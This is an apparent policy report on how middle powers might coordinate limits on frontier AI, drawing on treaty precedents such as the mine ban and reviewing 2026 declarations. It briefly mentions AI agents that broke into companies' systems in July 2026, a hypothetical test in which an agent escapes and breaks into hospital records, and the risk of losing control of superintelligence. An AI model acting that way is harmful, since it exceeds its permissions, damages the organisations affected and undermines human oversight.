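Chatham House thinks hedging suits states such as Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise to combine technology from several countries and face no immediate threat to their survival. It warns that hedging may make American, Chinese and European partners all suspicious. A hedging state would probably avoid an agreement that required an embargo on either great power. It might sign a conditional one whose heavy duties began only after a trigger was met, and hope that it never was. It could be more useful to the coalition as a neutral inspector.

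### Whether dependence defeats the middle powers

Gideon Rachman, a *Financial Times* columnist, doubts that middle powers can free themselves from the United States and China in the areas that matter most. He wrote *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) after Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, a Spanish translation in Búsqueda, gives more of the argument. Rachman credits middle powers with some successes. European countries replaced American funding for Ukraine, and Britain, Japan and Italy are building a fighter aircraft together. But he expects middle powers to remain dependent in technology, energy and diplomacy. He thinks their dependence in AI will grow, because American companies have far more money and computing power than any European or Japanese competitor.

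Michael Beckley, a political scientist quoted in Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, argues that smaller states could trade their loyalty for aid and market access during the Cold War, but that today's great powers compete within one world economy and would rather extract concessions than reward loyalty. Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, replies that the United States and China also rely on supplies that other countries control, and that American pressure may drive states to reduce their dependence.

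In *After Shenzhen, Europe Should Convene the Middle Powers*, Bertoldi and Buti see the same summit as a sign of American weakness. They think Trump threw away the influence that alliances gave the United States, and they want the EU to invite middle-power leaders to a summit on a few concrete priorities.

Rachman's argument is strongest against plans to build independent AI. A restraint coalition doesn't have to match American developers, but it must survive retaliation from the United States, which supplies its cloud services, its best models and much of its defence. His argument is therefore strong against an embargo and much weaker against shared testing, which gives Washington less reason to retaliate.

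### What each strategy assumes

| Strategy | Timing | Trust | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint coalition | Enough states join before a great power thinks superintelligence is close | Members stand by each other under pressure | Likely enough to justify heavy losses |
| Vassal's Wager | The patron wins before its rival can stop it | The patron stays generous once it no longer needs allies | The patron prevents it |
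| Forethought's bargain | Allies get their guarantees while the United States still needs them | Allies can enforce the deal, at first by threatening to turn to China | Low enough to go ahead if a pause proves impossible |
| Carnegie's scenarios | Unknown, so governments prepare for fast and slow progress | Mutual dependence makes a cut-off costly | Not one of the two variables |
| Hedging | Slow enough to postpone a choice | Both great powers tolerate a partner they share | Manageable with audits and testing |

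Delay is dangerous for most of these strategies. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers. If it does, a restraint coalition and Forethought's bargain both have a better chance now than later, and hedging would delay either one.

The largest disagreement is over whether the United States can keep control of superintelligence. A government that thinks it probably will has good reason to bargain for a share of the benefits. One that expects it to lose control gains nothing from guaranteed access, because the United States could not protect anyone, including itself. A government that is unsure can strengthen its position in the chip supply chain, which it could use either to bargain for access or to slow the race, but not both. If the Netherlands promised the United States a steady supply of chipmaking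 machines in return for access to American models, it could no longer threaten to withhold the machines to slow the race.

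## What earlier treaties without the great powers achieved

Smaller states have sometimes banned a weapon among themselves in the hope that the great powers would gradually give it up too. This method is slower than embargoes, export licences and market conditions, which all work by threatening a loss. The best-known attempt is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The United States, China and Russia have never joined.

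### How a ban can affect states outside it

A treaty does not bind states that stay out, but a government that uses a weapon most others have renounced has to explain itself. The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution supporting the mine treaty every year since 1997. In December 2024, 173 states voted in favour, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Six non-member states, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, told the Assembly that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims but had special security needs. China has generally voted for the resolution since 2005.

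A ban can also make a weapon less attractive for companies to produce. In 2002 Norway's government pension fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering from its investments because it made antipersonnel mines. In 2015 the company announced that it had left that business, although Singapore has not joined the mine ban treaty.

Allies that join a treaty can complicate military planning for a great power that does not. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to help anyone do what it prohibits, and in 2025 the United States was the only one of NATO's 32 countries outside it. American forces removed the mines they had stored in Norway, Italy and Spain. But Germany, Japan and Britain decided that American mines at bases on their territory were not under their control, and that the treaty therefore did not oblige them to object.

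Finally, critics inside the great power can cite a treaty as a standard. In 2010, 68 US senators wrote to President Obama in support of joining the mine ban. That was one more than the number needed to approve a treaty, but Obama never submitted the ban to the Senate.

### How smaller states negotiated the mine ban

In the early 1990s governments discussed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. In May 1996 they agreed only on a stricter protocol, which required antipersonnel mines to be detectable and those scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct after a time.

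In October 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban on anti-personnel landmines to a conference in Ottawa. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the guests by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. Austria wrote the draft, and a core group that included Norway, Belgium, South Africa, Switzerland, Mexico and the Philippines helped organise the talks. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six charities and human rights groups had founded in 1992, brought evidence and survivors to the meetings. Princess Diana's walk through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 drew wide public attention to landmines.

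The United States at first preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a UN forum in Geneva that also works by consensus and never started negotiations on mines. It joined the Ottawa group only for the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. American negotiators wanted an exception for Korea, another for mines packaged with anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused these demands and adopted the treaty without them.

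In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, 14 months after Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy's invitation. It entered into force in March 1999 without needing any great power to ratify it. Unlike the conditional AI agreements that some researchers propose, it required members to give up their mines whatever the largest military powers did. Negotiating outside the UN forums had a small lasting drawback, since Egypt and Iran still cite it as an objection to the treaty.

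### Stockpiles, production, trade and casualties

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must stop making, using and trading antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that 157 of the 162 members now say they have none in stock. Greece and Ukraine are more than 15 years past their deadlines for destroying stocks and still hold some. Russia, which is not a member, has about 26 million, according to past estimates by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

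More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines. About 40 had stopped by 2025, including four outside the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. But the number of states that make the mines or keep the option open then rose from 12 to 15 within a year. Human Rights Watch thinks India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea are producing or developing them.

Governments nearly stopped trading antipersonnel mines openly after the Mine Ban Treaty. Several states outside the treaty, including India, Pakistan and Israel, announced their own export bans. The most important exception came in late 2024, when the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised never to acquire them.

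The effect on casualties is harder to judge. News reports, such as Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*, often claim that mines hurt 25,000 people a year in the late 1990s, but this figure was an estimate. The campaign began counting individual cases in 1999 and recorded about 9,000 that year. The count fell to about 3,500 in 2013, the lowest total so far. It had risen to 7,093 by 2020, fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and reached 6,929 in 2025, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026).

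These totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and home-made mines. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of 6,279 recorded casualties, while improvised mines caused 2,077, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm. A treaty between governments has little effect on armed groups that build mines in workshops. Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that neither country has joined the treaty.

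### American policy since 1992

The United States moved towards the treaty for about twenty years and has since gone back and forth.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Signs a ban on exports passed by Congress |
| 1994 | Clinton | Calls at the UN for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines |
| 1997 | Clinton | Refuses to sign the treaty |
| 1998 | Clinton | Plans to join by 2006 if the armed forces find substitutes |
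| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops that plan, but promises to give up mines that do not destroy themselves |
| 2014 | Obama | Ends production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows use anywhere of mines that destroy themselves |
| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Removes the limit to Korea again |

Vic Mercado, the Pentagon official who announced the 2020 change, called mines a vital tool that American forces could not responsibly give up, particularly early in a war against a larger enemy, and said the strategic environment had changed since 2016. Hegseth gave similar reasons for the latest reversal in a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2025). He removed all geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise the use of mines, but kept the ban on mines that stay active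 indefinitely. American mines must still self-destruct within 30 days.

The United States may have used mines again soon afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) describes satellite evidence, gathered by the investigative group Bellingcat, that American aircraft dropped mines in Iran early in the current war. The White House would not comment. The campaign's 2026 report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), refers to anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not prohibit, but Gator, the system reportedly used, normally scatters antipersonnel mines as well.

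### What would have happened without the treaty

Some of the American restraint came before the treaty, so the treaty can't explain it. The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991, and it banned their export five years before the treaty. Companies also began to withdraw before anyone had signed, partly because of the campaign. In 1996 Motorola promised to stop supplying parts for mines, and by the following spring 16 other American companies had done the same after Human Rights Watch contacted them.

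American forces also had little need for antipersonnel mines, which made it easy to go without them. The Stimson Center notes that they operated without these mines for nearly 30 years. During most of that time they were attacking or occupying weaker countries, and mines are most useful to an army defending a long front.

The Mine Ban Treaty probably influenced American presidents' goals more than the policies that lasted. Clinton's 1998 plan set a goal of joining the treaty, and Obama's rules followed its main prohibitions everywhere except Korea. But the rule confining mine use to Korea came 17 years after the treaty and was in force for only about nine of the treaty's first 28 years. The limit that survived every change of president, on mines that do not destroy themselves, resembles a 1996 protocol that the United States helped write. That limit is stricter than the protocol in some ways,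 perhaps partly because of the stigma against mines.

Counting members that comply can also exaggerate a treaty's effect, because states tend to join when they already intend to do what it requires. An army gives up little by destroying old mines it no longer wants. Finland is a better test because it has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, and many of its officers valued mines so highly that the country did not join until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and bought other weapons to replace them. It is hard to see why Finland would have done this without the treaty.

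Casualties fell until 2013 for several reasons. Wars ended in Angola and elsewhere, and governments paid for large-scale clearance. The treaty helped raise that money and set deadlines for affected members. The United States, though outside the treaty, has also contributed heavily and was among the three largest donors in 2024. A state can therefore support part of a treaty's purpose while rejecting its main rule.

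### Bower's study of the mine ban and the International Criminal Court

The most thorough defence of treaties that the great powers have not joined is *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) by Adam Bower, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews. Bower asks whether a treaty can change behaviour widely when the strongest states reject it. A review in *E-International Relations* presents the book as a challenge to scholars who assume that great powers and their interests decide whether international rules succeed.

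Bower argues that a treaty belongs to a wider social system in which governments care how others judge them, so a new rule can put pressure on a state that has never accepted it. To test this, he compares the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, both of which the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of. For each treaty, he examines members and non-members separately, looking at what governments did and how they justified it.

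Bower finds that both treaties had a substantial effect. In an earlier article on mines, he describes widespread changes in behaviour among members, although no great power was enforcing the rules, and among non-members, including the United States. In his book, he calls the non-members' response "informal adaptation", meaning that they follow some of the rules without accepting a legal duty to do so.

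The International Criminal Court's record with countries outside its membership is more uneven. The United States has accepted the court when other countries' leaders were accused, but has fought it when American or allied leaders might be. In the court's early years it pressed other governments for immunity agreements, but in 2005 it let the UN Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya. Russia and China did not veto either referral. The United States imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again from 2025, mainly over investigations of American and Israeli conduct. After the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member that would have had to arrest him. The following year he visited Mongolia, another member, which did not arrest him.

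Bower's study has some limits as a guide for AI. He chose two treaties that many states had joined, so he cannot show how often such attempts fail. Officials may also use a treaty's language to defend what they would have done anyway, so their language is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. He published the book in 2017, when the mine ban was close to its greatest success. He returned to American mine policy in a 2020 article, *Entrapping Gulliver*, the same year that Trump abandoned the policy limiting mine use to Korea. Both works predate 2025, when his strongest claim, that members changed their behaviour, faced its hardest test.

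### Five members leave the mine ban

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five had left by 20 February 2026, the first states to withdraw from the treaty.

Military leaders in three of the five countries had earlier seen no pressing need for mines. The Finnish military wrote in 2022 that it did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. In January 2024, Latvia's commander said there were far more efficient and modern weapons. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the treaty. When Finland's prime minister announced the withdrawal, he said his country faced no immediate military threat.

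Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, thinks the five governments wanted to show their citizens that they were doing something, and doubts that mines help much against drones. Supporters of the withdrawals can reply that Russia has used mines very effectively to slow Ukrainian attacks, and that a small army facing a large one needs every cheap obstacle. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines. Finland plans to produce a million, about as many as it once destroyed, starting in 2028.

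Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty bars members at war from withdrawing. In July 2025 it declared it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not allow either. It has since made and used antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of its parliament, argued that Ukraine could not stay bound by rules that did not restrict its enemy.

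The other members did very little. By the campaign's count, at least 22 of them publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the treaty has no penalty for leaving and nobody proposed one. Simone Wisotzki, of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, called the withdrawals a dangerous precedent that other members might follow in a conflict. So far none has, and Lebanon joined during a conflict around it.

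The five governments left because of a neighbour that had never joined, which is a worrying precedent for AI. A coalition that limited AI before the United States and China did would have powerful outsiders from the start. Its members might accept that while they felt safe, but reconsider if an outsider used advanced AI against them. Finland, whose president published the September 2026 appeal for compulsory AI testing, has already left a treaty on a much less important technology because of an outsider.

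### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons stalled in 2006, Norway led a group of states that copied the Ottawa method and signed a ban in 2008. About 110 states now belong to it, but the United States, China and Russia again stayed out.

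The early results of the cluster munitions ban resembled those of the mine ban. Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) says that the United States had not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009, and attributes this to the stigma against them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made sales hard to approve. Several investors had already excluded the company.

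The restraint again weakened when a large war began. From 2023 the United States gave Ukraine cluster shells, some of which travelled through Germany, which belonged to the ban but did not stop them. Lithuania left the ban in March 2025. American companies had left the business, but the Pentagon has since signed a deal worth at least $210 million to buy new cluster shells from an Israeli manufacturer.

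### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, has had much less effect. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Neither has any member of NATO, because the alliance relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. The United States, Britain and France said on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend ever to sign it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 by 2025.

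Some supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons think it will work slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful. They note that the G20 declared in November 2022 that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats. But the G20 was responding to Russian threats over Ukraine, and governments had avoided using nuclear weapons for more than 70 years before the treaty existed. Some investors have also avoided nuclear weapons manufacturers because of the treaty, but those companies sell mainly to governments that intend to keep buying.

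Comparing the bans on mines and nuclear weapons suggests that the number of signatures matters less than what the great powers would have to give up. Both bans attracted 122 states at first, but the United States could fight most of its wars without mines, while no nuclear-armed government believes it could defend itself as well without its warheads.

### Mines, nuclear weapons and frontier AI

The table compares the features that probably most influenced how much each ban affected states that did not join. The AI entries are judgements about late 2026 and could change quickly.

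| | Antipersonnel mines | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value to the great powers | Low to moderate | Very high | High, and both expect it to grow |
| Visible victims | Thousands a year, mostly civilians | Survivors of two bombings and of tests | Few so far from the dangers a limit would address |
| Ease of substitution | Fairly easy, with drones, artillery and sensors | Hard | Easy for ordinary uses, hard for the most advanced |
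| Verifiability | No inspections, but mines leave evidence in the ground | Good for tests and nuclear material, poor for counting warheads | Large data centres are visible, but not what they compute |
| Number of producers | More than 50 states in the past, 15 now | Nine states | A few companies, nearly all in two countries |
| Harm one outsider can do | Mostly local | Potentially global | Potentially global |

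The small number of producers favours an AI norm more than any other feature. Most nuclear weapons programmes answer to a single government, but the leading AI developers are companies with foreign customers, investors and employees. They have more reason than an army to care about a bad reputation abroad, as Singapore Technologies Engineering did, and some have already accepted commitments that the US government has not. A company that could not hire researchers or borrow money cheaply because it refused outside testing might agree to the testing even if no treaty bound its government.

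Some AI restraints are also easier to accept because substitutes are available. A hospital or bank can usually manage with an older or smaller model while a new one is tested. The US armed forces could not so easily make up for China having a much more capable system, and a limit that asked them to accept that disadvantage would be closer to the nuclear ban than to the mine ban.

Military value is the most serious obstacle. American restraint on mines weakened when officials expected a war against a strong opponent, and they already see China as that opponent in AI. Norms against AI would therefore have to survive this rivalry from the start. The mine ban had most of its success in the calm years after the Cold War.

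The lack of visible victims makes it harder to build public pressure for limits on AI. Anyone could understand a photograph of a child who had lost a leg to a mine. Parents have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. These lawsuits may well lead to rules for children's products, but such rules would not limit the training of more powerful models. The AI agents that broke into companies' systems in July 2026 alarmed governments but did not physically hurt anyone. A serious accident could create more public pressure, though perhaps too late to prevent the kind of danger that worries supporters of a halt.

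Volunteers could also easily check compliance with the norm against mines. A researcher could photograph a mine, identify the factory that made it and publish the result. Nobody can photograph a forbidden training run in the same way, so charities could not monitor AI as the campaign monitored mines unless developers disclosed much more or employees reported them. Models that anyone can download and modify are also a close equivalent of improvised mines, which now cause more casualties than factory-made ones.

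The harm that one outsider can do matters most for the strictest limits on AI. If nine of ten armies stop laying mines, many people are spared injury even though the tenth continues, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Testing and incident reporting are more like the mine ban, since each developer that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw removes some danger whatever its competitors do.

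## What had been signed by December 2026, and how much of it binds

By early December 2026, middle powers had signed two political declarations on frontier AI, several statements between pairs of countries, and a treaty on AI and human rights. None of these texts caps the power of AI models or adds heavier duties as more states join. In 2025 a group of scientists and former politicians had asked governments to go much further and agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026.

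### The September Call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. Støre said he was responding to concerns that people at AI companies had raised about their own systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text fits on one page and makes three requests:

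1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

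The first request leaves open who would make the tests mandatory. If a company sets its own testing rule, it can also change it, and the leaders did not promise laws to prevent this. Only the second request covers the signatories' own conduct as governments, but it has no deadline. Støre compared the institution proposed in the third request to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in, whereas the Call asks UN members only to "explore" an institution.

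The capability thresholds resemble the conduct triggers that a conditional agreement could use, but crossing one would lead only to a meeting. Nobody has yet defined the thresholds, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate all such details. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the leaders also did not ask anyone to slow AI development.

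The official list, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| EU | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
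| Americas | Canada |

Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE signed through their foreign ministers. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, so her signature is not an endorsement by the other 19 EU governments. No country in Latin America or South Asia was among the first signatories. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian signatory, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE are also on the list.

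The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea were all absent. Two days before the launch, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, which remained open to other leaders. Leaders from 31 countries attended the follow-up meeting, so support has probably grown, but a government can attend without signing.

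### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Early reports listed ten companies and six governments. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes Japan's Sakana AI as the tenth company and omits the governments of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

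Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September Call and the Paris declaration. The other 15 signatories of the Call may not have been invited to Paris, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the declaration is open to new signatories. In total, 24 countries have signed at least one of the two texts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign.

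The companies made the most specific promise. They agreed to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". This covers models still in development, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts. But nobody set a date or said who would check the mechanisms.

The developers' promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already shows some of its models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could reasonably say it does not need to change anything.

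Governments promised to offer confidential channels through which employees of AI companies can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a common format and to create a public repository for them. Governments only recognised a need for clearer legal responsibility for harm that crosses borders, and they will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

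### Britain's path to the Manchester Compact

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to endorse the statement from a later summit in Paris, although its 64 signatories included China and the EU. A British spokesperson complained that the statement had too little practical content on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

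Britain also did not sign the September 2026 Call, even though Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He may have wanted to keep his own proposal separate. Britain signed the Paris declaration on 9 November and a statement with Norway on 12 November, and Burnham set out his G20 plans on 30 November.

The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits ministers from the two countries to "explore collaboration" on computing infrastructure, research and international rules. AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, would share what they know about testing and the risks of advanced AI. The two countries' armed forces would look for military AI systems to develop and test together, so the statement is as much about building AI as restraining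 it. It creates no legal rights or obligations, and all cooperation depends on available resources. The Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (March 2026) has very similar wording.

Statements like these can still be a useful first step towards shared testing, but either country could stop cooperating tomorrow without breaking a promise.

Burnham presented the Manchester Compact to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament. He wants the G20 to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office describes roughly as follows:

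1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, AISI was due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Britain would then spend 2027 trying to turn the guardrails into an agreement. Burnham has not said when it would be signed or whether it would bind anyone.

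Most of the Compact's value depends on how strict the standards turn out to be. A strict version of the first guardrail would keep some of the most advanced models from being released, because nobody can yet reliably show that they do what people want. A loose version might require only that each developer describe its own methods.

Burnham's plans for dealing with cyberattacks at home are much more precise. A bill he promised to pass would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would raise fines for companies that cut corners. The second guardrail would only require AI developers to be "quick".

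The Compact also differs from a coalition that acts before the great powers, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. The G20 normally adopts declarations by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. It adopted one in Johannesburg in November 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit, but Britain would probably find it harder to go ahead without the United States because the two countries work so closely together on defence and intelligence.

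### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty among these texts is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The first signatories were Andorra, Britain, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and others followed in 2025. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified the convention, and China has not signed.

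The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and three of them must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member. The convention did not appear to be in force in early December 2026.

Members must ensure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a government AI system refuses someone a benefit, that person should be able to learn enough about the decision to challenge it. Members must also address the risks from other companies, but each can choose to apply the convention's rules to them directly or take other measures.

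The convention exempts much of what matters for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might well cover a test in which an AI agent escaped and broke into a hospital's records, but it would not cover an ordinary training run, however powerful the resulting model.

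One clause comes close to restraint by requiring each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But a member could comply by making the assessment and deciding against a ban. Members would report on their progress within two years of joining and regularly after that, and a conference of the parties would discuss how the convention was working. The convention imposes no fines or trade penalties.

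### Five questions for a symbolic text

Whether a text is legally binding is a poor guide to its effect, because a treaty can require almost nothing and companies sometimes make expensive changes to keep a voluntary promise. Five more specific questions help to show how much effect a text is likely to have.

**Does it require anything new?** A government that promises to continue its current policy adds only a little embarrassment if it later stops.

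**Does the signer lose anything by complying?** It might lose money, sales, some secrecy or the goodwill of a powerful ally. If it loses nothing, it would probably have behaved the same way without the text.

Outsiders can detect a breach more easily when a government has promised to pass a law by a certain date than when it has promised "strengthened dialogue".

How much a commitment binds depends partly on what follows from a breach. A fine or the loss of access to a market is the strongest consequence, but a required public explanation is better than nothing.

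**Is there a trigger or a date?** Without one, a signer can always say that it is still working on its promise.

| Text | New duty? | Cost to the signer | Can others detect a breach? | What follows? | Trigger or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September Call | No, only requests | Almost none | There is little to breach | Nothing | None |
| Paris declaration | A few, mostly for companies | Low | Partly | Nothing | None |
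| UK–Norway statement | Only to explore cooperation | Staff time | Hardly | Nothing | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Depends on the standards | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing proposed so far | Standards due before Miami, agreement sought in 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, where national law is weaker | Low to moderate | Partly, through members' reports | Discussion among members | Five ratifications |
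| EU AI Act, for comparison | Yes | Moderate for developers | Partly | Fines, restrictions or recalls | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The Paris declaration is better than the Call because outsiders could check some of its promises. If France had no confidential channel for whistleblowers by the end of 2027, journalists could report that. But they could not check a developer's shutdown mechanism without access to its systems.

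How much the convention changes varies by member. It requires the least of the EU, which has the strongest enforcement powers of any member. The European Commission has said that the EU will implement the convention through the AI Act, so ratifying it required little that was new. Moldova has much less AI law of its own and might have to do more.

The Call fails nearly every question, but Stubb and Støre launched it to put a subject on the UN's agenda, not as an agreement between its signatories. It did fairly well by that measure. The preamble of the Paris declaration, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, and four governments that had not signed the Call (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) signed the Paris text.

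### Whether the signatories give anything up

A common objection is that countries without frontier laboratories can call for limits on AI because the limits would fall on others. Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models from 2025 supports this. Of the 89 models from the countries it lists, the signatories of the September Call produced one, from Canada, and the signatories of the Paris declaration produced three. South Korea produced five, the most of any country outside the United States and China, and signed neither text.

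Outsiders also learn little from a signature that obliges a government to do nothing. Suppose ten of twenty governments would honour a burdensome limit and the other ten would not. All twenty may sign a text that obliges them to do nothing, and an outsider still cannot tell which ten are serious. If signatories had to pass a testing law within a year, some of the less serious ones would refuse or miss the deadline. A conditional agreement relies on states convincing each other that they will act once the trigger is met, so texts like the Call do little to prepare for one.

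Some middle powers do host developers, and a real limit could hurt them.

| Country | Developers | Signed the Call? | Signed the Paris declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | LG, Naver, SK Telecom and others | No | No |
| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | Yes | No |

Britain probably has the most at stake. Google DeepMind, the most important AI laboratory in Britain, has its headquarters in London and leads the development of Google's Gemini models. A strict British law could apply to its offices and staff, but Google is an American company with data centres in many countries and could move much of the work elsewhere. The British government has accepted the principles in the Paris declaration, but Google did not sign it.

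France has shown how a national developer can change a government's position. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT and proposed self-regulation instead. The French developer Mistral AI had lobbied for lighter rules. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, but Mistral might well have escaped them if France had decided alone. The company later signed both the EU's code of practice and the Paris declaration.

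Canada and Cohere both signed the Paris declaration, which makes Canada the clearest case of a government and its leading developer accepting the same promises. Cohere mainly sells AI to businesses and governments, which often want proof that a system is safe. Independent tests might therefore help its sales, but a halt would not.

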